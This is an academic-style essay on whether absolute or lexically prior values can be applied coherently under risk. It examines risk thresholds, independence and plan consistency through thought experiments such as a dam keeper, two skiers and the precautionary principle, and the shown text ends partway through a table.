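Neither pairs nor non-standard numbers make the priority less strict. Suppose a new trial shows that, among patients without the gene, drug X kills one more patient per billion than previously thought. The two drugs are no longer equally dangerous for these patients, so the test is now pointless. The doctor must give Y at once, and the patient has ten days of headaches instead of an expected 3.8. The doctor would have to give Y even if it caused ten years of headaches. A lexical agent won't accept any extra risk of death to avoid headaches, however long they last, so it violates continuity.

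The lower value counts only when the risks to the higher value are exactly equal, which they hardly ever are. The parent buying a car seat will probably never get to compare prices. Two models will differ slightly in some test, and if they don't, one shop will be a slightly longer drive away. In Smith's version, you could drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, with a one-in-100-million risk of causing a fatal accident. If staying at home carries no such risk, you must leave your friend with the headache, and the same holds for any number of friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this approach "implausibly fanatical", because it reduces the risk of violating a constraint no matter what else is lost.

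In one sense this makes plans fragile, because news about a single death per billion patients can overturn the doctor's treatment. But she isn't being dynamically inconsistent when she changes drugs, since a full plan can specify in advance what to do if such news arrives, and she will still prefer to follow it when the time comes. The bigger problem is that she should give up almost anything else to get such news, because a test that could lower the risk of death by one in a billion is worth any number of headaches.

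### Huemer's three options

Could someone keep the priority but apply it less strictly to risks? Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that there is no good way to do so. Suppose an act would certainly produce a great deal of the lower value but has a probability p of going against the higher one, and the alternative does neither. A defender of lexical priority can give three answers:

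- Count every risk. If p is above zero, the agent must choose the alternative.
- Count only certainty. If p is below one, a large enough amount of the lower value can justify the act.
- Set a risk threshold. The priority applies only when p is above some level between zero and one.

Lexical expected utility gives the first answer. Huemer applies it to a view of Derek Parfit's, on which no amount of lesser goods can make up for the loss of one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose you can give money to an art school or to a charity that would greatly improve many lives that are now barely worth living. Almost anyone with training and an income has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece, so the search for masterpieces could take every charitable donation in the world and leave the poor with nothing.

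On the second answer, the higher value never affects decisions, because no donation is certain to produce a masterpiece. People who hold, with Elizabeth Anscombe, that one must never knowingly punish an innocent person face the same choice. Courts may punish no one if any doubt about guilt forbids punishment, but the prohibition protects almost nobody if only certainty of innocence does. On the third answer, acts that are each permitted can add up to a forbidden combination.

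Huemer also says that the first answer threatens to make every act wrong, since any act might break a promise you have forgotten. Lexical expected utility avoids this conclusion because it only requires the agent to choose an act with the lowest risk, and any finite set of options contains at least one. But someone who followed this rule would still spend their life minimising the probability of broken promises.

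The doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that a person intends from harm that they merely foresee, doesn't remove the difficulty with the first answer. If the absolute prohibition covers only intended harm, we can often be sure of complying. A pilot, for example, may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians but may be certain of not intending it to. But Huemer doubts that people can be certain about their own intentions, some of which may be unconscious. A more serious problem is that we can intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. We then have to decide what probability of innocence makes the harm absolutely wrong, with the same three answers to choose from. Narrowing the prohibition to people who aim at the innocent as such doesn't help, because it would excuse a pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government and doesn't care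 whether the victims are innocent.

Huemer concludes that we should give up lexical priority. If an act that is certain to punish an innocent person has a large but finite weight W against it, then an act with probability p of doing so has weight p × W against it. On this view, justice can still outweigh nearly everything else. Other philosophers instead put an upper limit on the lower value, which lets them keep an absolute prohibition when an act is certain to punish an innocent person.

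None of this shows that the first answer is incoherent. Huemer objects that its demands are absurd, but people disagree about that. Cardinal Newman thought that a single minor sin was worse than any amount of worldly suffering, and someone who believes this might also accept that any chance of a sin is worth avoiding, whatever the worldly harm. Most people who speak of absolute values do not live this way, which suggests that they hold a weaker view than they think.

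### Gustafsson's argument for continuity

Gustafsson tries to show that violating continuity is irrational in itself, not merely too demanding. In his example, someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death to get the second bar. Suppose this person already holds a gamble that yields two bars with probability q and death otherwise. They would pay any price that leaves two bars better than one to exchange the gamble for two bars for certain, because two bars minus the price are better than one bar, which is better than the gamble. They would pay the same price however close q is to one. Even if the chance of death were one in a trillion, they would pay, although the gamble would almost certainly have given them two bars for free.

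A second money pump works against people who would take any chance, however small, of getting something of higher value. For example, a donor who gives priority to masterpieces would pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of one. The donor will then almost certainly end up with what they started with, minus the payment.

Gustafsson calls this almost a money pump, because the seller does provide something and the buyer is better off for having paid in some state of the world. His conclusion therefore needs another premise, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of getting anything in return. He admits that this may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses. He also notes a rule that compares lotteries first by the probability of the worst outcome, then by that of the next worst, and so on. An agent that follows this rule violates continuity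 but satisfies the other three axioms, and nobody can pump it for a sure loss.

A seller could take everything a lexical agent owns by charging it to remove enough tiny dangers, and the agent would nearly always turn out to have paid for nothing. But the agent would have approved of every payment at the start, knowing all the probabilities, because each one reduced a risk that it cares about more than money. By contrast, Alex, who pays a dollar to keep a computer he already owns, gets nothing in return in any state of the world.

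Gustafsson considers the reply that the preference for life over death might be infinitely strong. He answers that someone with this preference should pay any finite amount for the smallest reduction in the risk of death, which seems fanatical. But he grants that an infinite difference may justify paying that much, and he finds his argument compelling only if rational agents have no infinite differences in their preferences. Defenders of lexical priority deny this, so the argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

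### The precautionary principle

Lexical utilities have been applied in debates about environmental and health policy. Under the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version doesn't specify how a government should choose between policies, and some philosophers doubt that any coherent rule could. Orri Stefánsson argued in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that the problem comes from allowing some trade-offs between the risk of catastrophe and ordinary goods, as most defenders do to avoid seeming absolutist. The resulting rule may be intransitive. It may also ban a set of chemicals while allowing each one in the set, even if the chemicals don't interact.

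Martin Peterson had reached a similar result, but a critic objected that it assumed all outcomes were comparable. Stewart, in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, drops that assumption, greatly weakens the condition on trade-offs, and still reaches impossibility results. So allowing incommensurable outcomes is not enough by itself to avoid the problem with the principle.

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches reject the trade-offs altogether. In their model, u₁ is −1 if an outcome is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, so EU₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe. A government first minimises this probability and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. The model satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, so a government that uses it is also consistent over time. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) point out in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*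 that no separate precautionary principle is needed, since caution follows from maximising expected utility once catastrophes have their own level.

Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, use the model to work out how to divide resources among several catastrophic risks. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the government minimises the expected number of them. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne add a level for ethical catastrophes. Someone who thinks detaining an unconvicted suspect is worse than any terrorist attack puts the two harms on different levels. Someone who thinks the harms are comparable, so that preventing an attack could justify the detention, puts them on the same level. The consistency proof works for any finite number of levels.

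Bartha and his co-authors also defend the model on practical grounds. Officials often know that one policy carries more risk of disaster than another without knowing either probability, or exactly how bad the disaster would be. They can still use a lexical rule to choose between the policies, and trying to calculate ordinary expected utilities might produce worse results. This is a good reason to use lexical utilities as an approximation, but it doesn't show that avoiding catastrophe has absolute priority.

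In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson accepts much of the practical case but finds a problem with the line between catastrophes and other harms. Suppose a government decides that an epidemic is catastrophic if x patients need intensive care. Its experts agree that avoiding a lockdown would lead to at most x − 1 such patients, and that the economic gain is worth it. Then an adviser whom nobody trusts predicts x patients. Because the adviser might be right, no economic gain can now justify avoiding the lockdown. The model therefore gives one more patient, a tiny difference for a whole society, more weight than any amount of money.

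The government could say that the line is vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. Then, in a long series of policies that each add one patient and enough economic gain to make up for it, the government prefers each policy to the one before. But the last policy is clearly catastrophic and the first clearly isn't, so the government also prefers the first to the last. Its preferences are now circular, like Alex's over the three computers, and it has lost the consistency that made lexical utilities attractive. If it tries to break the circle by permitting neither option wherever the comparison is unclear, it will sometimes have no permissible option.

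The difficulty also arises outside epidemics. *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005) discusses a series of outcomes, described by Larry Temkin, that runs from very good to disastrous in small steps. It seems reasonable to accept some risk of an outcome that is only slightly worse, but to refuse any risk of the disaster. In a separate note, Stefánsson proves that, given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, nobody can do both if the underlying value is continuous, like lifetime income. Someone who refuses every risk of the disaster must therefore refuse, at some step, every risk of a slightly worse outcome.

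A defender can avoid drawing a line by counting every death at the higher level, as in the doctor's example. Steel and Bartha suggest that each patient's death might be a catastrophe. Stefánsson replies that this may be true for the staff of a small hospital but not for a society. If it were true for a society, economic gains could not justify even the smallest increase in the expected number of deaths.

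Preventing human extinction is a better candidate for lexical priority, because there is a clear difference between extinction and its absence. But even the smallest difference in extinction risk would still decide which option to choose. In 2008, before the research centre CERN first ran the Large Hadron Collider, critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. Courts dismissed lawsuits over the risk, and CERN's safety review found no danger. Stefánsson thinks CERN was right to go ahead, but doubts that its physicists could be absolutely certain the critics were mistaken. If running the collider added any chance of extinction, the lexical rule would have required CERN to abandon it, however much physicists stood to learn. Ignoring risks below some threshold would have allowed the experiment, but such a threshold can violate independence, on which the consistency of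 lexical plans depends.

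## Why does ignoring small risks to an absolute value make plans change?

A lexical agent can keep to its best plan only by counting every risk to the higher value. Most people who hold absolute values ignore a risk if it is small enough, such as the risk of killing a pedestrian on the way to the airport. But a small risk now can be a small chance of having to run a large risk later, so someone who ignores only small risks can approve of a plan and reject one of its steps. Many small risks also add up to a large one, so the same person can approve of every step and reject the whole plan.

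### Morally insignificant risk

Adam Bjorndahl, Alex John London and Kevin Zollman propose an exception for small risks in *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. They consider everyday decisions that offer a material benefit and carry some risk to dignity, rather than the tragic cases critics of Kant often look for, in which respecting one person means failing to respect another. If dignity is above all price, no material benefit can justify risking it, and a Kantian seems unable to build a bridge that might collapse. They answer that some risks to dignity are morally insignificant, so an agent may accept such a risk for a material benefit and still respect the difference in value between persons and things.

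The risk must be insignificant, not merely outweighed. If a large enough benefit could outweigh a small risk to someone's life, a larger benefit could presumably outweigh a larger risk, and dignity could then be traded against other goods. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological Decision Theory*, counts the proposal among many on which absolutists should ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. Philosophers have also proposed ignoring small chances to address other puzzles. In one, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest seems to justify handing the wallet over.

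The simplest way to separate insignificant risks from significant ones is a risk threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the agent first rules out every option with a 1% or higher chance of violating the absolute value, provided at least one option remains. It then uses its other values to choose among the remaining options, as if none of them carried any risk.

Any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, imagines someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. It is hard to see why going to the game would be perfectly all right if the chance of breaking a promise is 27% but strictly forbidden if it is 28%. Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, but it is 50% in the simplest cases, which seems far too lax for a judge who might be punishing an innocent person. People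 could perhaps accept an arbitrary threshold, as they accept arbitrary speed limits, if applying it gave consistent results over time.

### A large risk that will probably never arise

Suppose the keeper of a dam refuses to do anything that has at least a 1% chance of killing someone. There is a 2% chance of a flood this winter that would destroy $10 million worth of crops. For $50,000, she can install a relief gate that would save the crops if she opened it during the flood. But opening it would send water past the hut of a man she can't warn in time, with a 30% chance of drowning him. If she keeps the gate shut, he is safe and the farmers lose their crops. For another $30,000, she can install a gate that opens automatically in a flood and that nobody can stop.

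| Plan | Probability that the man drowns | Average cost, including lost crops |
|---|---|---|
| Install no gate | 0 | $200,000 |
| Install a gate and open it in a flood | 0.6% | $50,000 |
| Install a gate but keep it shut | 0 | $250,000 |
| Install an automatic gate | 0.6% | $80,000 |

The 0.6% is a 2% chance of a flood multiplied by a 30% chance of drowning. The risk in all four plans is below the keeper's threshold, so she chooses the cheapest and installs the ordinary gate. She needs the gate only if there is a flood, but opening it then has a 30% chance of killing the man, so her rule forbids it. Either way, she has paid $50,000 for a gate she doesn't use, when installing nothing would have had the same result for free.

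The keeper's values require her to leave her plan, whereas Abraham's only permitted him to leave his. She must leave it even though she foresaw everything that has happened and still cares about the same things.

So far the keeper has been naive. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she won't open the ordinary gate in a flood, so she buys the automatic one. The danger to the man and the safety of the crops are the same as if she opened the ordinary gate herself, so the extra $30,000 only protects her from her own later refusal. A resolute keeper installs the ordinary gate and opens it when the flood comes. She does best on average, but she has to do something that has a 30% chance of killing a man, and her only excuse is that a flood was unlikely.

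All this happens because the threshold violates independence. In a flood, the keeper must prefer keeping the gate shut to opening it. If we mix each of these options with a 98% chance of no flood, she prefers the mixture in which she opens the gate. More generally, suppose an agent has a probability p of reaching a point where it would run a risk r, and its threshold is t. Seen from the start, the risk is p × r. The agent will approve of the plan but reject the act whenever

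t ≤ r < t/p.

Suppose an agent ignores risks below 1%, and there is a 2% chance of a flood. If a risk arises only after a flood, the agent multiplies it by 2% when planning ahead. Any such risk from 1% up to 50% is therefore ignored beforehand but counts once the flood happens, so the agent's plan can change. A lexical agent, which compares risks without a threshold, avoids this problem because multiplying two risks by the chance of a flood never changes which is larger, although it can take a risk below a fixed threshold.

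When the two verdicts conflict, it is natural to trust the later one. Suppose a factory manager has the same threshold and knows there is a one in 10,000 chance that a worker will get caught in a machine this year. Restarting the machine after an emergency stop costs $20,000. Whether the manager plans to stop the machine if a worker gets caught or to let it run, the risk is below the threshold. Letting it run is cheaper, so the manager plans to do that. Once a worker does get caught, the risk is above the threshold, so the manager must stop the machine, as any decent person would. The mistake was approving the plan to let it run, which looked acceptable only because the manager treated every risk below 1% as zero.

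### Many small risks

The opposite conflict arises when every step is safe enough but the plan is not. Suppose the keeper can release water once a month from January to October. Each release does some good and has a 0.6% chance of drowning someone, which is below her threshold. But if she makes all ten releases, the chance that someone drowns is 1 − 0.994¹⁰, or about 5.8%. Even two releases carry a risk of about 1.2%, which is above her threshold, so she must reject any plan with more than one.

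In January, then, she plans a single release and makes it at once. By February nobody has drowned. Another release has a 0.6% chance of drowning someone, so if she considers only future risks, she may plan it. She can do this every month until October and so complete a series she would have rejected in January.

Reasoning backwards prevents this, but it has the odd result that the keeper makes only the October release, even if the January one would have done far more good. She knows that she will release water in October, when there are no later months to consider. A September release would therefore bring the risk ahead of her to 1.2%, so she can't make one then. The same reasoning rules out a release in August and in every earlier month.

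Independence fails here too. On its own, a February release is better than no release. But suppose both options are mixed with a 0.6% chance that the January release drowns someone, in which case the keeper will make no more releases. The total risk is then about 1.2% with the February release, which is too high to ignore, and 0.6% without it, so she must prefer not to make the February release.

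Should the January release still count against her in February? This is similar to asking whether Kay must take account of the holiday she turned down. *Anton's Game* (2017), an article about how deontologists should approach a decision they face repeatedly, also raises questions about both the morality of sunk costs and the significance of tiny probabilities.

Huemer argues that we can't solve the problem by applying the threshold to the agent's whole series of acts. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and courts convict only when the defendant's chance of being innocent is below a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. Over a million trials, these courts would still almost certainly punish someone innocent, so a limit on the whole series would forbid the policy. If each jury had to consider other juries' risks, the standard of proof would rise with every conviction. If each jury considered only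 its own risks, then under a 5% threshold, a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next trial, while a new jury would need only 95%.

The same trouble arises when the higher value is something to promote. In another of Huemer's examples, a donor has $20,000 and can help the poor or support two struggling artists, who need $10,000 each. The donor gives artistic masterpieces priority over relieving poverty. Suppose the threshold is again 1% and each artist has a 0.6% chance of producing a masterpiece. Supporting both gives a chance of about 1.2%, which counts for more than any help to the poor. Supporting only one gives a chance below the threshold, which doesn't count. So it seems obligatory to support both artists, even though each gift seems misguided on its own.

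If the gifts are a year apart, the donor will change plans. In the first year the donor gives $10,000 to one artist, intending to support the other next year. By then the first artist has finished, successfully or not, and the second artist's 0.6% chance is below the threshold, so the donor gives the remaining $10,000 to the poor. The donor has now supported exactly one artist, which was the worst of the three options at the start.

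### Two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described the best-known case against thresholds in 2006, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it. Two skiers are heading down a mountain. Each will trigger an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Your moral theory requires you to kill someone who is deliberately attacking others if nothing else will save them, but absolutely forbids you to kill someone who unknowingly endangers others. You can't tell whether either skier knows about the danger. Suppose your threshold is 10%, and each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent, independently of the other.

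You ought to shoot each skier, considered alone, because the 6% chance that he is innocent is below the threshold. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%, so you may not shoot both. As Lee-Stronach (2018) recounts in *Morality Under Risk*, Jackson and Smith call this an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma". The dam keeper was free to skip a release, but you have a duty to take each shot, so you do wrong whether you stop after one or shoot both.

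Right acts sometimes combine badly, but this doesn't seem to help a defender explain the case of the skiers. In Huemer's example, a bomb disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting the red wire or the blue wire, but will set it off by cutting both. Cutting the red wire is right only if she doesn't also cut the blue one. Shooting one skier, however, has no effect on the other. Each shot seems right whether or not you take the other, and it is hard to see how two such acts could be wrong together.

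Another reply is that we should judge each shot alone. Jackson and Smith then imagine that you can kill both skiers with one bullet. This single act has an 11.6% chance of killing someone innocent, which exceeds the threshold. It isn't plausible that you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one. Tarsney answers that one bullet can carry out two separate choices, but concedes that this doesn't work if you can only hit both skiers or neither. Whether you may fire that bullet would then depend on whether you could also have shot the skiers one at a time.

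The case becomes a problem about plans if the second skier appears after you have shot the first. If you consider only the risk of the next shot, you must take it, although your plan excluded it. If you also count the risk from the first shot, you must let ten people die. But if another marksman had shot the first skier, you would have to shoot the second to save those ten people, even though the second skier would be just as likely to be innocent.

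### A threshold for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that when a constraint rests on what an individual is entitled to object to, the threshold should apply to each person separately. Each skier can object to a 6% chance of being killed while innocent. But nobody faces an 11.6% chance of this, and the two skiers together aren't a further person who can object. You may therefore shoot both, with two bullets or with one. The reply also helps with criminal justice, where courts are nearly certain to punish some innocent people every year, but the risk to any particular individual can be very low.

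Petra Kosonen, whose argument Barrington summarises, disputes that we can judge a risk by what it means for each person separately. Kosonen also favours ignoring small probabilities, but uses the idea to argue against the principle that whatever is better for everyone is better overall. The risk to each individual may be small enough to ignore while the risk to the group is not. An option could then be better for every individual but worse from an impartial point of view. If Kosonen is right, the fact that neither skier has a complaint doesn't settle whether you may shoot both.

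The original problem also returns when several risks fall on the same person. Lee-Stronach adapts an example from Jackson and Smith's later work, in which a patient has three life-threatening conditions. For each condition there are two drugs, one that will cure the patient and one that will do harm, and the doctor isn't certain which is which. Suppose each treatment has a 4% chance of harming the patient and the threshold is 10%. The doctor may give any one treatment but not all three, because together they carry an 11.5% risk. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer than cases involving many people, so the per-person threshold is still some improvement.

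Lee-Stronach raises another difficulty about duties to persons. A doctor might have a duty not to harm this particular patient, or not to harm any patient, whoever that may be. The reply to Jackson and Smith works only for duties of the first kind. If the doctor treats two patients and has a duty not to harm whichever of them would react badly, the risks to both count together again. Defenders could keep adding assumptions about rights, persons and the boundaries of an act, but Lee-Stronach compares this to Whack-A-Mole. The problem comes from how the threshold relates risks to one another, so it is likely to come back in a different form.

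Huemer's strongest counterexample concerns large numbers of victims. Joe is a soldier in a just war and may not impose a risk of more than 10% on any innocent person. He can end the war in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

- Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- Bomb a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent non-combatants and a 90% chance that all are combatants.
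- Let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city contains a million innocent people.

The first is clearly the least bad and the third is monstrous, but the per-person threshold rules out only the first, because it imposes slightly more than a 10% risk on one man. Under this rule, if Joe had to either shoot the brother or destroy a city, he would have to destroy the city.

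The problem is worse if the computer only picks the city and Joe has to launch the missile himself. Before the computer picks, everyone in the ten cities faces a 10% risk, so Joe may adopt the plan. Once it has picked, a million people face certain death if he launches, so he must not launch. Joe can be certain that he will have to abandon his plan, whichever city the computer picks, while the dam keeper had only a 2% chance of having to abandon hers. The per-person threshold does not help the keeper either, because her plan endangers only one man.

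### How finely to divide the possibilities

An agent could instead apply the threshold to each possible state of the world separately, treating any state whose probability is below the threshold as impossible. Barrington objects that the agent's choice will then depend on how many states there are. Boris and Doris are military commanders who must not kill civilians, and each wants to test a missile. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning, and the threshold is 0.3%. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's malfunctions, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians inside or one with 101.

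Boris has to count the 0.4% chance of killing 100 people, so he is not permitted to fire. Doris faces two bad possibilities, each with a probability of 0.2%. Both are below the threshold, so she ignores them and is permitted to fire. Yet her missile is as likely as his to kill civilians, and would kill the same number on average.

We can't avoid this by telling the commanders to use a better description, because the buildings are different and each commander has described the situation correctly. There is also no limit to how much total risk an agent could ignore. If a missile had a 50% chance of malfunctioning and could then hit any of 200 buildings, all with different numbers of people inside, the probability of each bad outcome would be only 0.25%.

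News can also change Doris's plan, even though she foresees everything she might learn. Suppose that before she fires, an engineer offers to tell her which building a faulty missile would hit. If it is the building with 99 people, the chance of killing 99 people rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, and she is no longer permitted to fire. The same thing happens if it is the building with 101. So Doris is permitted to fire now, but she knows that she won't be after hearing either answer. If the test is valuable enough, she will pay the engineer not to tell her.

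The dam keeper's threshold avoids this problem because it applies to the total probability of killing someone. Under that rule, Doris faces a 0.4% risk and has to treat her missile as Boris treats his. But two of Barrington's other objections still apply. Like the factory manager, an agent that ignores every risk below a threshold doesn't care whether such a risk is small or much smaller. It also doesn't care how bad the ignored outcome would be, so it would accept a small risk of killing a thousand people as readily as the same risk of killing one.

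Barrington adds that treating a possibility as if it could not happen distorts other decisions that depend on it. The agent will refuse any bet on it, however generous the odds. For the same reason, a keeper who had installed the automatic gate and ignored the 0.6% risk would see no reason to spend even a dollar on moving the man's hut to higher ground.

### Is the dam keeper irrational?

The sophisticated keeper pays $30,000 for an automatic gate that does nothing she couldn't have done herself. Johanna Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) that losses of this kind are weaker evidence of irrationality than they seem to be. Thoma is examining the general claim that rational agents must satisfy the sure-thing principle, and she uses the example of Frieda, who has the preferences Allais described. Frieda plans to gamble on winning $5 million, but knows that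 when the time comes she will prefer a sure $1 million. Like the ticket holder in Gustafsson's example, she would pay to commit herself to the gamble.

Thoma asks which of Frieda's ends the payment fails to serve. Instrumental rationality is about taking the best means to one's ends, so we can't call Frieda irrational until we know what her ends are, and in particular whether they include only the outcomes of her choices or also the gambles themselves.

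If Frieda cares only about outcomes, paying is a mistake, because she could have followed the same plan for free and been richer whatever happened. But then gambles matter to her only as a way of getting outcomes, so she doesn't have to give in to her preference for the sure $1 million when the time comes to choose. She can carry out her plan, as Edward McClennen recommends, and avoid the loss without changing her attitude to risk.

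If Frieda also values gambles in their own right, the certainty of getting $1 million is one of the things she wants. She will take the certain $1 million when the time comes, unless she has paid to prevent herself. But we can no longer show that she is failing to serve her ends, because the payment gets her a gamble that she values in itself.

Critics have to assume that Frieda values gambles in themselves when they say that she will pay, and that she doesn't when they say that paying is irrational. Thoma thinks the argument against Frieda succeeds only by switching between these assumptions, but doesn't say which is right.

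The keeper can defend herself in the same two ways. If all that matters to her is whether the man drowns, she should install the ordinary gate and open it in a flood, as she planned. If she thinks that exposing him to a serious risk violates his dignity, whether or not he drowns, she has good reason to keep the gate shut. The second view seems closer to Kant's. Someone who points a partly loaded revolver at a stranger and pulls the trigger has failed to respect the stranger, even if the gun doesn't fire.

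But this view makes the automatic gate harder to justify. The keeper won't expose the man to a 30% risk in a flood, but she will install a machine that does exactly that. She could say that the risk that matters is the one at the moment she acts, which is only 0.6% when she installs the machine. That is consistent, but it would hardly reassure someone worried about the man in the hut.

Thoma also points out that this kind of defence can justify too many preferences. If gambles can be ends in themselves, even the least controversial principles of choice under uncertainty lose their instrumental justification. Someone who preferred a gamble that was certain to turn out worse than another could apparently use the same defence.

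## Which ways of specifying an absolute value keep plans coherent?

A dam keeper who ignores every risk below 1% can end up paying for a gate that she later refuses to open. A doctor who gives survival lexical priority over comfort avoids this problem, but she must let a patient suffer ten years of headaches to avoid an extra one-in-a-billion risk of death. Several philosophers have proposed specifications between these two, which we can compare using four tests.

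- Certainty: when an act is certain to violate the value, the agent refuses it, whatever lesser goods it would bring.
- Ordinary risk: the agent may still drive, build bridges and do other everyday things that carry a small risk of violating the value.
- Plan and steps: the agent gives the same verdict on a plan in advance as on its steps when the time comes.
- Foreseen learning: the agent never approves of an act while knowing that it will reject the act whatever it learns.

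A fixed risk threshold passes the tests of certainty and ordinary risk but fails the other two. Unrestricted lexical priority fails only the test of ordinary risk.

### What independence demands

Lexical plans stay consistent because lexical preferences satisfy independence, which also limits how much risk an agent can accept. Let S be the status quo, and let V be a violation together with whatever benefit it brings. An agent that passes the certainty test prefers S to V, however large the benefit. Now mix each option with S, so that the agent gets S anyway with probability 1 − p. Mixing S with itself gives S, so independence requires the agent to prefer S to a gamble that yields V with probability p and S otherwise, for every p above zero.

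So if a benefit comes only with a violation, no chance of that violation is small enough to accept. Suppose that opening the dam keeper's gate in a flood were certain to drown the man in the hut. She would refuse to open it, since no quantity of crops is worth his life. Independence then requires her to reject any plan to open it in a flood, even if the chance of a flood is one in a billion.

Everyday risks are different, because their benefits usually arrive when nothing goes wrong. A driver almost always reaches the shop without killing anyone. Suppose an option brings a violation with probability r, brings a benefit without a violation with probability b, and otherwise leaves the status quo unchanged. We can treat it as a two-stage lottery. The first stage decides whether anything happens, which has probability r + b. If something does, the second stage decides between violation and benefit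 in the ratio r to b. By independence, the first stage doesn't affect whether the agent prefers the option to the status quo, so the preference depends only on that ratio.

An agent can therefore accept small risks and keep its plans consistent, provided that it compares each risk with the chance of the benefit. In the keeper's original case, opening the gate in a flood has a 30% chance of drowning the man and a 70% chance of saving the crops without harming him. In advance, these chances are 0.6% and 1.4%. The ratio between them is unchanged, so the verdict should be the same. A fixed threshold fails because it depends only on the risk r. Applying the threshold to each person separately doesn't correct this, and neither does calling small risks morally insignificant, as Bjorndahl, London and Zollman do.

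### Judging each act by itself

Many small risks pose a related difficulty. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, considers theories that absolutely forbid an act because of its possible outcomes and their probabilities, whatever the alternatives are. If such a theory permits some risks of a violation and forbids others, it must set a threshold. The threshold might depend on the probability of a violation, the expected number of violations or some other measure of risk.

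Lee-Stronach then assumes that the moral features of one act don't affect those of another, and that redescribing the same conduct doesn't change whether it is permitted. If each act in a series falls on the permitted side of the line, the series is permitted when described act by act. But a long enough series crosses the line when described as a whole, and is then forbidden. So no theory of this kind can meet all of these conditions.

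A defender could say that one level of description is the correct one, or that a series of acts has moral features that none of the individual acts has. Lee-Stronach leaves these replies open but thinks they will be hard to spell out without ad hoc choices.

The same theories have a second problem when every option exceeds the threshold. Lee-Stronach gives the example of being forced to play Russian roulette on someone with either five or six bullets in a six-chamber revolver. Using five leaves the victim a chance of survival, and there is no reason to use six. Yet on a theory that judges each act by itself, both options are equally wrong.

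A rule for absolute values therefore has to compare the available options. Lee-Stronach proves that both lexical priority and a limit on the value of lesser goods can satisfy all the conditions. But one of these conditions is weaker than the test of ordinary risk, because it requires only that some risky act is permitted in some situation. Lexical priority meets this condition because it permits the least dangerous option when every option is dangerous, yet it still forbids driving to the shop if staying at home is safer.

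### A budget for risk

Since small risks add up, an absolutist could limit the total risk, including risks already taken. Suppose the keeper's limit for the year is 1%. If the January release of water would do the most good of the ten, she can plan to make only that one. After she makes it, its 0.6% risk still counts even though nobody drowned. She has only 0.4% left in February, which is too little for another release, so she keeps to her plan.

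Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, merely because the other has used up more of a lifetime budget. This objection is part of an argument that starts with a modest permission and ends by rejecting absolutism:

1. One person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.
2. A thousand people may each do this independently, although at least one innocent person will almost certainly die.
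3. One person may do it a thousand times in her life.
4. She may do all thousand acts at once.
5. She may do them with a single movement, by pressing a master button.
6. She may press the master button when there are no separate buttons, so that she makes only one choice.
7. She may press it when the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. She may press it when she knows their names.

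Each case seems hard to distinguish from the one before, but the last permits killing ten people for certain to save ten thousand. A risk budget stops the argument at the third case. Stopping there can be awkward. In Huemer's jury example, the standard of proof would rise with every conviction.

A budget can also stop the keeper from following her plan for the gate if she measures each risk when she acts. Opening the gate in a flood carries a 30% risk, which exceeds her budget, although the plan to open it carried only a 0.6% risk. She can avoid this conflict by measuring every risk from the start of the year, because the 0.6% then fits her budget both in advance and during the flood. But suppose the chance of a flood is 0.5% and opening the gate is certain to drown the man. Measured from the start of the year, the risk is 0.5%, so the budget allows her to drown him. She then fails the certainty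 test, as the argument from independence implies for anyone who accepts a small chance of a violation that brings its own benefit.

Measuring risk from the start also makes her duties in a flood depend on what she would have done without one. Suppose she had planned a spring release with a 0.5% risk if there was no flood. Her total risk would be 0.6% plus 98% of 0.5%, or about 1.1%, which is over budget. She would have to give up either the release or opening the gate, although she could never do both in the same year.

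### Leaving out remote possibilities

Lee-Stronach also proposes a version of lexical priority that leaves some possibilities out of the decision. Suppose, for example, that a public official is considering a higher speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy it, but pedestrians might misjudge the cars' speed. The official gives pedestrians' safety lexical priority over passengers' enjoyment.

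| Option | Chance that pedestrians are careless | Safety value if they are | Expected safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.1% | −1,000 | −1 |
| Keep the limit | 45% | −2 | −0.9 |

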